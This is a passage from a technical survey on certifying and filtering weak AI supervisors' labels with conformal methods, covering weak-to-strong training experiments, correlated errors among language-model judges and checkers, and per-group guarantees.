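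Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, recommends computing this minimum rejection rate before attempting certification. Five open models answered an average of 80.4% of the questions in NQ Open, a set of factual questions, incorrectly. To keep the error rate among accepted answers at or below 10%, a gate must reject at least 78.2% of all answers. Kotte also shows that a gate can reach the minimum only if its score ranks right labels ahead of wrong ones.

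Real gates reject much more than the minimum. In the Conformal Labeling experiments with a 10% target, the minimum was 33.7% of labels for both CLIP on ImageNet and Llama-3.1-8B on MedMCQA, but the gate rejected 70% of CLIP's labels and 79% of Llama's. Better scores could recover about half of the rejected labels for either model, but recovering the rest, about a third of the pool, would require a better supervisor.

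### What expensive checks can cover

Defenders of certification reply that a few trusted labels can be enough, even if they are slow and expensive to get. The two-worlds argument fails once experts check a random sample, because in the second world they would find that the first label they check is wrong. The sample can be small if the error target is moderate. If a panel of specialists charges $1,000 per question, 300 trusted labels cost $300,000, or 30 cents per item in a pool of a million.

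Panels suit questions that several specialists can settle given enough time, such as the diagnosis in a difficult scan. The resulting guarantee is about agreement with the panel. Choi and colleagues note that correcting for human mistakes requires knowing the human error rates and assuming that the human and the automated judge err independently, given the true answer.

Formal proofs give more certain labels for mathematics and for programs with a complete specification. But failing to find a proof doesn't show that a claim is false. If the developer keeps only the claims that someone has proved or disproved, the calibration set is no longer a random sample of the pool.

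A developer who can wait can check forecasts, and predictions about whether a molecule will work, against later outcomes. Outcomes are less useful for choosing between actions, because a patient's recovery under one treatment doesn't show what would have happened under another.

Past outcomes and published proofs can serve as trusted labels without a wait, but the supervisor may have seen them in training. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) studies evaluators who have only a model's outputs on test items it may have trained on. They can estimate the model's accuracy only if a small number of distinct items make up most of the distribution, as with common questions to a transit company's chatbot. For most other tasks, the trusted labels have to be new.

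Expensive checks therefore extend certification to many tasks on which ordinary annotators fail. They don't help with tasks where no amount of money would settle a randomly chosen item in time, such as judging whether a plan will remain safe for decades or whether a very large program contains a hidden flaw. Nor do they help with questions on which specialists disagree about what counts as a right answer. The two-worlds argument still holds in all these cases, and a developer who applies a threshold from checkable tasks to them is assuming that the scores mean the same thing on both.

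## The case that students need useful labels rather than certified ones

Developers filter a supervisor's labels to train a better student, so some researchers judge a filter by how well the student performs and treat the error rate among accepted labels as a rough clue at best. Recent experiments give this view some support. Students trained on labels that were nearly a third wrong have come close to students trained on true labels, while others trained on labels that were 93% right have fallen far behind. If filters with no guarantee already provide most of the benefit of true labels, using hundreds of trusted labels to obtain a certificate may be unnecessary for training a good student.

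### How Trust Functions filters labels

*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) provides the best evidence for this view. Most of its supervisors are language models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters, and its students have up to 14 billion. The method doesn't rely on the supervisor's stated confidence. A language model represents the text it has processed so far as a long list of numbers called its hidden state. Earlier research had found that hidden states often differ between right and wrong answers, even when the model sounds equally sure of both. The method has four steps.

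1. Have the supervisor answer questions from a dataset with true labels, and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Train a small neural network, the trust function, to predict these marks from the supervisor's hidden state at the last token of its answer.
3. Have the supervisor label the pool, and use the trust function to estimate the probability that each label is right.
4. Keep the n labels with the highest estimates and train the student on them.

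The trust function is an uncertainty score with the sign reversed, and step 4 is a gate without a guarantee. The true labels in step 1 don't have to come from the pool. For general knowledge, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained the trust function on MMLU and applied it to five other multiple-choice benchmarks. For mathematics, they trained it on the MATH dataset and applied it to Omni-MATH, a set of harder, olympiad-level problems. Only the chess experiment drew the trust function's training puzzles and the pool from the same source.

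They compared this filter with random selection, the supervisor's own confidence (computed from its probabilities or stated in words), agreement between two supervisors, and reward models that other developers had trained to score answers. Every method kept the same number of labels. With OLMo2-1B as supervisor, the student OLMo2-13B averaged 73.8% on the five general-knowledge benchmarks before training and 74.7% after training on unfiltered labels. The average rose to 76.7% when the student trained on labels that two supervisors agreed on, and to 78.4% with labels chosen by the best reward model. It reached 80.9% with labels chosen by the trust function and 81.2% with true labels.

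The table shows this result alongside five others. "Unfiltered" means labels selected without looking at their reliability.

| Task, supervisor and student | Right among kept labels | Untrained student | Unfiltered labels | Filtered labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, OLMo2-1B to OLMo2-13B | 92.9% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Omni-MATH, Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B | 68.5% | 10.9% | 19.6% | 22.0% | 22.9% |
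| Omni-MATH, Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-8B | 68.5% | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| MATH, Gemma3-1B to Llama3.1-8B | 95.4% | 45.8% | 43.0% | 51.1% | 51.7% |
| Chess, Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-14B | 95.3% | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| Chess, OLMo2-1B to OLMo2-13B | 93.0% | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

Uzunoğlu and colleagues summarise each result as the share of the gain from true labels that the student recovered:

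recovery = (student − untrained student) / (student with true labels − untrained student)

For OLMo2-13B on general knowledge, this ratio is 7.1/7.4, or 96%, with the trust function and 12% with unfiltered labels. Performance gap recovered, the measure Burns and colleagues used, is more lenient because it starts from the supervisor's score. The supervisor, OLMo2-1B, scores only 43.1%, so by that measure OLMo2-13B would have recovered 81% of the gap before any training.

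### Doubts about the general-knowledge result

Most of the 6.2-point advantage that filtered labels gave OLMo2-13B comes from one benchmark, OpenBookQA. There, unfiltered labels lowered the student's accuracy from 65.4% to 54.2%, while filtered labels raised it to 78.8%. Without OpenBookQA, the average advantage falls to 1.6 points.

The trust scores on OpenBookQA are also suspiciously good. Nearly every right answer scored higher than every wrong one, and the filter kept only right labels, although the supervisor answered only a third of the test questions correctly. The scores were almost as good on the two ARC science benchmarks but ordinary on SciQ and SocialIQA, where a right answer outscored a wrong one 78% and 69% of the time, respectively.

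A likely explanation is that the trust function had already been trained on the answers. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report training on about 100,000 MMLU questions. MMLU itself has about 16,000, but it comes with an auxiliary training set of about 100,000, which its creators compiled from older benchmarks, including ARC and OpenBookQA. If Uzunoğlu and colleagues used this set, the trust function was trained on the true labels for many of the questions it later scored.

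SciQ and SocialIQA therefore give a fairer test. Averaged over these two benchmarks and all eight students, accuracy was 66.9% before training, 73.6% with unfiltered labels, 74.8% with the trust function and 74.9% with true labels. A much simpler filter, which selected labels by the supervisor's own confidence after showing it five worked examples, did almost as well, at 74.6%.

These figures weaken the case for reading hidden states, but they are further evidence against certificates. Unfiltered labels already produced about five sixths of the gain, and true labels would have added only 1.3 points, so no certificate could have improved the students much.

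Uzunoğlu and colleagues helped every filter by using true labels from the pool to choose n, the number of labels to keep. For general knowledge, they set n to the number of labels the supervisor had got right, up to a limit of 2,000. For mathematics, they multiplied that number by the trust function's precision on its training data. A developer without true labels would have to guess how many of the supervisor's labels to keep, and a calibrated gate is designed to determine that number.

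### A training set with a third of its labels wrong

On Omni-MATH, the trust function kept 416 of 2,749 answers from Qwen3-1.7B, and only about 285 of them were right. Students trained on these answers still recovered 92.5% (Qwen3-4B) and 91.0% (Qwen3-8B) of the gain from true labels on AIME, an American high school math competition. For the 8B student, the remaining gap was not statistically significant. A gate with an error target of 5% or 10% would have rejected this training set.

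The way the students learned may be part of the explanation. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained them with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the student writes several solutions to each problem and training favors the solutions whose final answer matches the label. If the label is a wrong number that none of the student's solutions arrives at, they all receive the same reward, and the student learns almost nothing from the problem. A wrong label therefore does harm mainly when the student sometimes makes the same mistake as the supervisor. In ordinary supervised training, by contrast, the student has to imitate every label, so a wrong label always trains it toward a wrong answer.

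Training may also improve the student by bringing out skills it already has, even when the labels are wrong. Other researchers have reported that some Qwen models get better at mathematics even under spurious rewards, which are unrelated to whether an answer is right. The Omni-MATH results are compatible with this explanation, since unfiltered labels recovered between 73% and 85% of the gain. For the 8B student with the 1.7B supervisor, filtering added only 0.6 points. The comparison doesn't include a student trained on random labels, which would have shown how much of the improvement depends on the labels at all.

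Uzunoğlu and colleagues tried to rule out spurious rewards by repeating the experiment with Llama3.1-8B as the student, whose model family seems much less prone to the effect. Gemma3-1B was the supervisor, and the student trained on 500 problems from MATH. Unfiltered labels lowered the student's score from 45.8% to 43.0%, and labels selected by the supervisor's confidence lowered it to 41.3%. Labels selected by the trust function raised it to 51.1%, close to the 51.7% from true labels.

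This shows that the filter can help a model outside the Qwen family. But 95% of the labels it kept were right, so the experiment doesn't test whether Llama could also learn from labels that are a third wrong. The harm from unfiltered labels suggests that it might not. The evidence that students can learn from so many wrong labels therefore comes from Qwen models, and spurious rewards may still explain those results.

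### Which puzzles, and whose mistakes

The two chess results in the table are hard to reconcile with the idea that the error rate decides how the student turns out. About 95% of the labels kept for Qwen3-14B were right, and it beat the same model trained on true labels by 4.2 points. About 93% of the labels kept for OLMo2-13B were right, and it fell 13 points short. (Recovery is a generous measure in chess, because untrained models often fail to write a valid move and score zero. Students get credit for learning the format.)

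Uzunoğlu and colleagues ran two further experiments with the Qwen students to find out why filtered labels could beat true ones. The filter tends to keep easy puzzles, so they first drew puzzles at random with the same mix of difficulty as the filtered set. Training on these puzzles gave the 1.7B student most of the filter's advantage over unfiltered labels, the 4B student about a third, and the 8B and 14B students none.

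They then kept the filtered puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the dataset's. This changed about 5% of the labels and lowered the 14B student's score from 44.1% to 43.6%. That was still well above the 39.9% it reached with true labels on other puzzles, so the choice of puzzles mattered much more than the remaining errors. Where the supervisor and the dataset disagreed, Stockfish, a chess engine, often rated the supervisor's move higher. A gate calibrated on the dataset's answers would have counted these good moves as errors.

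### Students that become supervisors

A filter that works once might also work repeatedly. In chess, Uzunoğlu and colleagues used Qwen3-0.6B as the first supervisor and trained a larger student on its filtered labels. That student then supervised a still larger one, and so on up to Qwen3-14B. The final student solved 48.2% of the test puzzles, compared with 44.1% for direct training with the smallest model as supervisor and 46.1% with the 8B model. The same chain without a filter reached 39.1%, slightly below the 40.0% from training on true labels.

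Each new supervisor has its own hidden states and needs its own trust function, so the chain uses true labels at every step and could not be built for a task without them. Uzunoğlu and colleagues chose chess for this experiment because the website Lichess provides enough labelled puzzles. They found that 1,000 labelled puzzles are enough for a usable trust function, though 50,000 give a much better one.

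Certified gates can also miss their error target when they are used repeatedly. Huang and colleagues put Conformal Labeling into a loop that labels images of handwritten digits, retrains the labelling model and then labels more. With a 5% target, the final error rate was 5.61%. They suggest that items chosen in later rounds may no longer follow the same distribution as the calibration items, and that controlling the expected error rate in each round doesn't control it for all the rounds together. In the same loop, Colander, which has no formal guarantee, had an error rate of 3.45% but accepted 84% of the items, compared with 94% for Conformal Labeling.

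### Using the student's own answers

A strong student may answer correctly where the supervisor is wrong. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, therefore replace some of the supervisor's labels instead of discarding them. They use other datasets with true labels to train the student to predict whether it can answer a given question correctly. If the predicted probability is above 80%, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the supervisor's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

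With Qwen-1.8B as supervisor and Qwen-14B as student, the method raised the share of the performance gap recovered from 45% to 71% on SciQ, from 18% to 41% on BoolQ (yes/no questions about a short text) and from 21% to 45% on CosmosQA (everyday reasoning). It helped less with GPT-2, a much weaker supervisor. With GPT-2's labels, the student recovered only 15% of the gap on BoolQ.

The 80% threshold is the same for every task and comes with no error rate. If the student is confidently wrong, training on its own answers reinforces the mistake. A developer with a trusted sample could use it to calibrate a gate for the student's answers, just as for the supervisor's, because the rank argument applies to any labeller whose answers were fixed before calibration.

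### When students correct their supervisor

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) helps predict which errors a student will copy. It starts from the idea that every item has neighbours, such as paraphrases of the same text. A good student usually gives neighbours the same answer. If a wrongly labelled item has many correctly labelled neighbours, the student can't copy the wrong label without also getting those neighbours wrong. Training penalises those mistakes, so the student tends to ignore the wrong label.

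Their bound makes this precise for all the items that share one true class. Let w be the share of these items that the supervisor labels wrongly, d the share on which the trained student disagrees with the supervisor, and r the share on which the student's answer changes for some neighbour. The number c measures how closely correctly and wrongly labelled items are connected. If c is 0.8, for example, a group containing half of the correctly labelled items has neighbours among at least 40% of the wrongly labelled ones. This needs to hold only for sufficiently large groups of a kind that the student's errors could produce. The bound is

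student error ≤ d + w·(1 − 1.5c) + r·2w/(1 − 2w)

With c = 0 and r = 0, the bound reduces to d + w, which holds for any student. A larger c lowers the bound, and if the bound falls below w, the student is guaranteed to be more accurate than its supervisor. The theorem also requires w to be below one half and the student to fit the supervisor's labels reasonably well.

They tested the theory on film reviews with a very crude supervisor. It labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a simple classifier that used text representations from a pretrained language model. The table gives the student's worst result from five training runs.

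| Reviews | Supervisor's error | Measured c | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the supervisor's mistakes on negative reviews but, on balance, none on positive ones. Bounds computed from a slightly tighter version of the formula predicted both outcomes. These bounds are only estimates, because c depends on the worst group of items, and Lang and colleagues had to search for that group with a heuristic that may miss it.

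The theory explains why the same error rate among accepted labels can be harmless in one training set and harmful in another. Suppose a gate accepts 1,000 labels, 100 of them wrong, which meets a 10% error target. If the errors are scattered among similar items with correct labels, the student will probably still answer many of those items correctly. But if all 100 concern the same drug interaction, and the gate accepted no correct labels for similar questions, the student can learn the mistake without contradicting any other label.

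A student can also do well on items that its supervisor never labelled. On reviews that the crude rule left unlabelled, the student's error was 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones. The student can therefore still learn to label an item that a gate rejects, if the training set contains enough correctly labelled neighbours of that item.

### The hard questions a filter removes

Filters tend to reject hard questions because the supervisor is least certain about them. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*. Their supervisor answered each mathematics problem ten times, and they kept a problem only if enough of the answers agreed. As they raised the required agreement to 100%, the kept labels became more accurate, but the average difficulty of the remaining problems fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on the MATH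 dataset's five-level scale. The share of problems about counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%.

When DeepSeek's 7B chat model supervised its 67B model, the student was most accurate on 5,000 test problems with the loosest of three filters. In the table, the second filter requires the same agreement as the first. Shi and colleagues then had the trained student answer each rejected problem ten times, added the answers that were consistent enough, and trained the original 67B model again on the larger set.

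| Agreement required | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| After filtering the supervisor's labels | 20.0% | 17.6% | 16.8% |
| After adding the student's labels for rejected problems | 21.3% | 19.5% | 18.8% |

The student scored 20.1% when trained on true labels, and the supervisor scored 9.3%. Raising the required agreement from 30% to 50% lowered the student's score by about three points, and relabelling the rejected problems recovered two of them. A stricter filter also leaves fewer problems to train on, which may explain part of the drop.

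Filtering still helped. On a smaller test of 500 problems, the student scored 16.8% with unfiltered labels, 17.6% with the strictest of these filters and 21.2% with the loosest. The second round of labels also needed a filter. In an experiment with Llama 3 on school-level word problems, Shi and colleagues added all of the student's answers unfiltered, and accuracy stayed the same or fell at every threshold they tried.

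A stricter error target makes a certified gate reject more labels, starting with the most uncertain, and even an ideal uncertainty score doesn't measure how much the student would learn from each label. A developer who lowers the target α from 10% to 5% may therefore get more accurate labels but train a worse student.

Losing hard questions doesn't always hurt training much. On Omni-MATH, 83% of the labels that the trust function kept for Qwen3-1.7B came from the two easiest of five difficulty bands, which held only 25% of the pool. The students still improved almost as much as they did with true labels. Where hard questions matter, a developer could, like Shi and colleagues, label the rejected items with the student, then calibrate a second gate on trusted labels for those items. *Trust or Escalate* similarly passes undecided pairs to a stronger judge.

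### What a good test score leaves open

Defenders of certification can point out that every student score in these experiments comes from a test with true answers. Without such a test, nobody would have known that the trust function helped Llama or that confidence-based selection harmed it. On a task that nobody can check, a developer would have to assume that the filter works. That assumption can be wrong, since a trust function that Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained on chess ranked right general-knowledge answers above wrong ones only 56% of the time, barely better than chance.

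A developer who has a trusted sample, though, can use it to test the student directly. If a student gets 80% of 500 randomly drawn questions right, its true accuracy is within about 3.5 percentage points of 80% with 95% confidence. This test measures what the developer cares about and doesn't require a theory of how errors in the labels carry over to the student. But the developer can run it only after training the student. A developer who trains many students and picks the best will also overestimate its accuracy, unless they test it again on a fresh sample.

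A good average can also hide serious errors. Of the kept Omni-MATH labels, 31% were wrong overall. The error rate was 20% for the easiest problems but about 80% for the 51 labels in the two hardest bands. A student could learn mostly sound methods for easy problems and mostly wrong answers for hard problems, and a test made up mainly of easy problems would barely reveal the errors on hard ones.

This objection also applies to certificates, since they control only an average. To protect a particular group, the developer needs trusted labels from that group, either to calibrate a separate gate or to test the student.

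### Conformal methods inside training

Few studies have gone on to train a model on the labels they certify. Huang and colleagues did so in one experiment, using artificial data with ten classes. They trained a classifier on 2,000 true labels and had it label 20,000 more items. They used true labels for 2,000 of these as the calibration set and applied their gate to the other 18,000 with a 10% target. They then retrained the same kind of classifier on the original 2,000 labels plus those that passed the gate.

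| Classifier | Labels accepted | Wrong among accepted | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 6,142 | 9.7% | 64.9% | 69.6% |
| Neural network | 5,715 | 8.9% | 65.7% | 68.3% |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 4,006 | 9.6% | 59.8% | 60.1% |

The gate met its target in all three cases, but the gain ranged from almost five points to almost nothing. The guarantee covers the accepted labels, not the retrained classifier. The experiment also omits two comparisons that matter to a developer: training on all 18,000 labels unfiltered, and adding the 2,000 calibration labels to the training set, which would have doubled the number of true labels there. And since each classifier learned from its own labels, the experiment doesn't test weak supervision of a stronger student.

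*Conformal Feedback Alignment* and *Adaptive Conformal Guidance* (both 2026) use conformal measures of uncertainty as weights, so that less reliable feedback has less influence on training. Weighting doesn't produce a set of accepted labels whose error rate could be certified. The coverage guarantee still applies to the prediction sets used to compute the weights, but it doesn't limit how often the trained model is wrong.

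No published study appears to filter a weak supervisor's labels at a certified error rate and then train a much stronger language model on them. Uzunoğlu and colleagues come closest. In a separate experiment on chess, they used 3,000 labelled puzzles to choose the loosest trust threshold at which an upper bound on the error rate was at most 10%. This threshold accepted 16.1% of the pool, and its error rate on new puzzles stayed below 10%. They don't report training a student on these labels.

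Their bound also isn't a valid certificate, because they tried 3,000 thresholds without correcting for the number tried. With the correction, the lowest bound was 15.1%, so no threshold met the target. This failure comes more from a loose bound than from poor scores. The chosen threshold accepted about 474 of the calibration puzzles, and at most 24 of those labels can have been wrong if their bound stayed within 10%. The exact binomial bound for 24 errors in 474 is just under 7% at the same 90% confidence. Testing thresholds in a fixed order from strict to loose, as Jung and colleagues do, would avoid the correction and would certify this threshold if the stricter ones before it also passed.

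## Errors the supervisor and its checkers share

A weak supervisor's mistakes usually follow a pattern. For instance, it may misread every question that contains a double negative, or miss one kind of tumour on every scan. Contrary to a common objection to conformal guarantees, such systematic errors don't break exchangeability as long as the developer draws the calibration items at random from the pool and has correct labels for them. But the errors can be concentrated in one group of items while the average error rate stays within the target. Whoever supplies the calibration labels can also make the same mistakes as the supervisor, which hides those mistakes from the gate.

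### Patterned mistakes and exchangeability

Exchangeability depends on how the calibration items are chosen, not on which items the supervisor gets wrong. Suppose the supervisor reverses the answer to every question with a double negative, and such questions make up 4% of the pool. A random sample of 500 items will contain about 20 of them, and checking against the trusted labels will reveal that all 20 answers are wrong. The wrong answers left in the pool are errors of the same kind, so the rank argument behind Conformal Labeling still applies to them.

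Huang and colleagues' theorem holds for any supervisor, so even an adversary who chose which labels to corrupt couldn't break the average guarantee, provided they chose before the random draw. However, exchangeability fails if the mix of items differs between the calibration set and the pool.

### When the errors pile up in one group

Suppose the supervisor mislabels 2% of the items in nine tenths of the pool and 60% in the remaining tenth. Out of every 1,000 labels, 18 + 60 = 78 are wrong, or 7.8%. A gate with a 10% error target can accept the whole pool, and its guarantee still holds.

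Conformal Labeling would usually accept every label. With 999 trusted labels, it accepts everything if the supervisor made at most 99 mistakes on those examples, and on average it makes 78. The uncertainty scores don't affect the result in that case, so the bad group is accepted even if the supervisor was noticeably less sure about it.

Three quarters of the wrong labels in this training set come from one tenth of the items. Wrong labels outnumber correct ones in that tenth, so a student that learns from similar items will tend to learn the mistake. The trusted labels contain evidence of this, but the guarantee on the average error rate doesn't use it.

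### When the checker makes the same mistakes

Shared mistakes are worse, because they make the measured error rate itself too low. Take yes/no questions, and suppose a checker answers the calibration items in place of a trusted source. Let e be the supervisor's error rate, η the checker's error rate, and c the share of items on which both are wrong. When both are wrong they give the same answer, so the comparison counts the supervisor as right. They disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. The supervisor alone is wrong on a share e − c of the items, and the checker alone on a share η − c, so

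measured error = (e − c) + (η − c) = e + η − 2c

If the supervisor and the checker err independently, c equals eη, and the measured error is higher than the supervisor's true error if the supervisor is right more than half the time. But the measured error is lower than the true error when c is greater than η/2, that is, when the supervisor shares more than half of the checker's mistakes.

The table applies the formula to the supervisor from the example, whose true error rate is 7.8% in every row.

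| Checker | η | c | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 0% | 0% | 7.8% |
| Errs independently on 3% of items | 3% | 0.2% | 10.3% |
| Errs only by repeating half of the supervisor's mistakes in the bad group | 3% | 3% | 4.8% |
| Errs only by repeating all of the supervisor's mistakes in the bad group | 6% | 6% | 1.8% |
| The supervisor itself | 7.8% | 7.8% | 0% |

The second and third checkers are equally accurate, but the second makes the gate more cautious and the third makes it unsafe. With the third checker, the measured error rate is 4.8%, so a gate with a 5% target can accept the whole pool, although 7.8% of the labels are wrong. A larger calibration set would not help, since it would only make the 4.8% estimate more precise. If the supervisor were checked against itself, the measured error rate would be zero, however many of its labels were wrong.

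The two effects can also cancel. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) uses the same identity to explain when agreement between models can be used to estimate their accuracy. In its example, two classifiers each get two of four items wrong, with one mistake in common. They agree on half of the items, so their agreement rate equals the accuracy of each, even though both perform no better than chance.

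A checker that is wrong more than twice as often as the supervisor can't make the supervisor look more accurate than it is, because c is at most e and therefore stays below η/2. The risk comes from a fairly accurate checker that fails on the same hard items as the supervisor.

With more than two possible answers, the supervisor and the checker can both be wrong and still disagree. Suppose the supervisor's error rate is e, the checker's is η, and both are wrong on a share c of items. If they give the same wrong answer on a share s of items, the measured error is e + η − c − s, which is too low when c + s exceeds η.

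Medical researchers meet this problem when they evaluate a new test against an imperfect older one. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a numerical example in which the new test detects 80% of cases and the older test detects 50%. If the two tests err independently, comparing them gives the correct figure of 80%. If their results among the sick have a correlation of 0.4, the new test appears to detect 96%, because the older test also misses many of the patients the new test misses, and the comparison doesn't count them as cases.

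### How often models make the same mistakes

Language models make the same mistakes far more often than they would if their errors were independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a second set of questions, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

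Models from the same developer agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models. On the first set, a model one standard deviation more accurate than average shared about 5 percentage points more of its wrong answers with other models, while having the same developer added 2 points. On the second set, having the same developer added about 7 points and accuracy added about 1. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capability increases. Replacing an old checker with a better one therefore lowers η, but the new checker may share a larger fraction of its remaining errors with the supervisor.

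Kim and colleagues also graded models using another model's answers as the reference. With each reference model, this method overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same developer, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. This bias matters for a gate because a developer who can't afford experts would naturally use a stronger model to check the weak supervisor, and the measured error would then be too low.

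Most of these models are now old, but later results look similar. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Some apparent shared mistakes may be errors in the answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000 in MMLU-Pro, that all 37 of its models answered wrongly. If the models had picked at random among the nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%. When every model gives the same "wrong" answer, a specialist should check the key before the answer is counted as a model error.

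### Nine judges, two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether agreement among several models could replace trusted labels. The study used nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct.

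Kohli summarised the overlap as a number of effective votes. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors and k is the number of judges, then

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges count as nine independent votes when the correlation φ between them is 0, and as one vote when it is 1. The measured correlation was 0.39, which gives 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

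All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If they had erred independently, fewer than one such item would have been expected. All nine gave the same label on 319 items, and 29 of those labels were wrong. A gate that accepted only unanimous labels would therefore have rejected two thirds of the pool and still had an error rate of 9.1%, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

Choosing judges from different developers made little difference. The three most correlated pairs all combined models from different developers, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each developer reduced the effective votes to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the overlap.

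Many of these items are contentious, so part of the measured error is disagreement with the majority label on items that divided the human annotators. This doesn't fully explain the result, because the nine judges still supplied only 2.67 effective votes on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, and 1.99 on a set of preference judgments with definite right answers.

### Why agreement can't reveal shared errors

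Under independence, the disagreements among three checkers would be enough to work out how often each is wrong, with no trusted labels at all. For equally accurate checkers with error rate e and yes/no questions, the disagreement rate d between any two satisfies

1 − 2d = (1 − 2e)²

Now suppose each of the three is wrong on 10% of the items. All three are wrong together on 6% of the items, and their other mistakes don't overlap. Any two then disagree on 4% + 4% = 8% of the items. From this, the formula gives an error rate of 4.2%, less than half the true rate.

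Allowing classifiers' errors to overlap leaves too many unknowns. *Agreement Rate Initialized Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Ensemble Classifier Aggregation* (2018) uses 13 classifiers, which have 8,191 separate and joint error rates. There are fewer equations than error rates, so solving for them requires an assumption. The paper assumes the classifiers err independently, which leaves 13 rates to estimate.

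Medical statistics has the same problem. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* considers applying a new test twice and a reference test once. The three results can combine in eight ways, which gives seven independent frequencies, too few to estimate the 13 unknowns in a full model. The review therefore assumes that the reference test errs independently of the new one. When *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* simulated tests whose errors were correlated with the reference's, every correction method it tried performed poorly.

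More complex ways of combining the votes have the same limit. Kohli tried a standard method that estimates each judge's error rates only from how often the judges agree, and it did slightly worse than a simple majority on the main task. Weighting the judges by their accuracy, which requires correct labels, raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

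### People who see the model's answer

Human checkers can also come to share the supervisor's mistakes, because a model's confident answer influences them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The participants first answered alone and then questioned a language model, knowing that it was usually but not always right. It was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

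Alone, the participants were right 55% of the time. With the model's help they reached 71%, less than the 75% they would have got by always accepting its answer. On average, the odds they gave to the model's answer rose about 4.5-fold when it was right and 2.2-fold when it was wrong. In a second study, people became more confident in a model's answers, including incorrect ones, after researching them online.

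These participants were not specialists, and an expert would probably defer less. A developer can remove this source of shared error by having experts answer before they see the supervisor's label. That works for a diagnosis or a multiple-choice question, but not for judging a long proof or program, since the expert has to read the supervisor's work to assess it.

Recchia and colleagues tested a partial remedy for such cases by having half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. These participants deferred to the model less and were right more often when it was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly better. The remedy could still help with calibration, which depends on the checker catching the supervisor's mistakes.

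People and models can make the same mistakes without influencing each other, so hiding the supervisor's answer from its checkers doesn't remove these mistakes. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators supply between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, roughly twice as many as the nine models. This comparison favours people because whichever label most annotators chose counts as correct, even if it reflects a misconception they share.

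Experts often disagree, which shows that some of them are wrong. Foody and Huang (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, cite disagreement of up to 25% among experts in medical research and about 30% in the interpretation of satellite images. Such imperfect reference labels can make a classifier look better or worse than it is, depending on the kind of errors they contain.

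### Guarantees for each group

If the supervisor makes too many errors on one group of examples and the calibration labels are correct, the developer can run a separate gate for each group. Huang and colleagues did this on MMLU, with Qwen3-32B as the supervisor and a target error rate of 10%. With a single gate, the error rate met the target overall but exceeded it on machine-learning questions, one of three subjects they examined. When they split the calibration set and the pool by subject and ran Conformal Labeling within each part, the error rate was below 10% in all three.

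In the earlier example, a separate gate would measure a 60% error rate among the labels in the bad group. To lower the error rate among accepted labels to 10%, it would have to reject at least 56% of that group, and it would reject nearly all of it if the scores were poor.

Each group needs its own trusted labels. With a 5% target, Conformal Labeling needs at least 39 trusted labels to accept half of a group, so the 57 subjects of MMLU would require at least 2,223. Guarantees for a single run require more trusted labels. If 20 groups each have a 5% chance (δ) of missing the target, one of them will miss it on average. Dividing δ among the groups limits the chance of any miss to 5%, but it raises the minimum number of accepted calibration items from 59 to 117 per group, or 2,340 in total.

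The more serious requirement is that the developer must name the groups in advance and be able to tell which group each pool item belongs to. This is easy when the groups are subjects or languages, but nobody can tell from an item alone whether the supervisor has a misconception about it.

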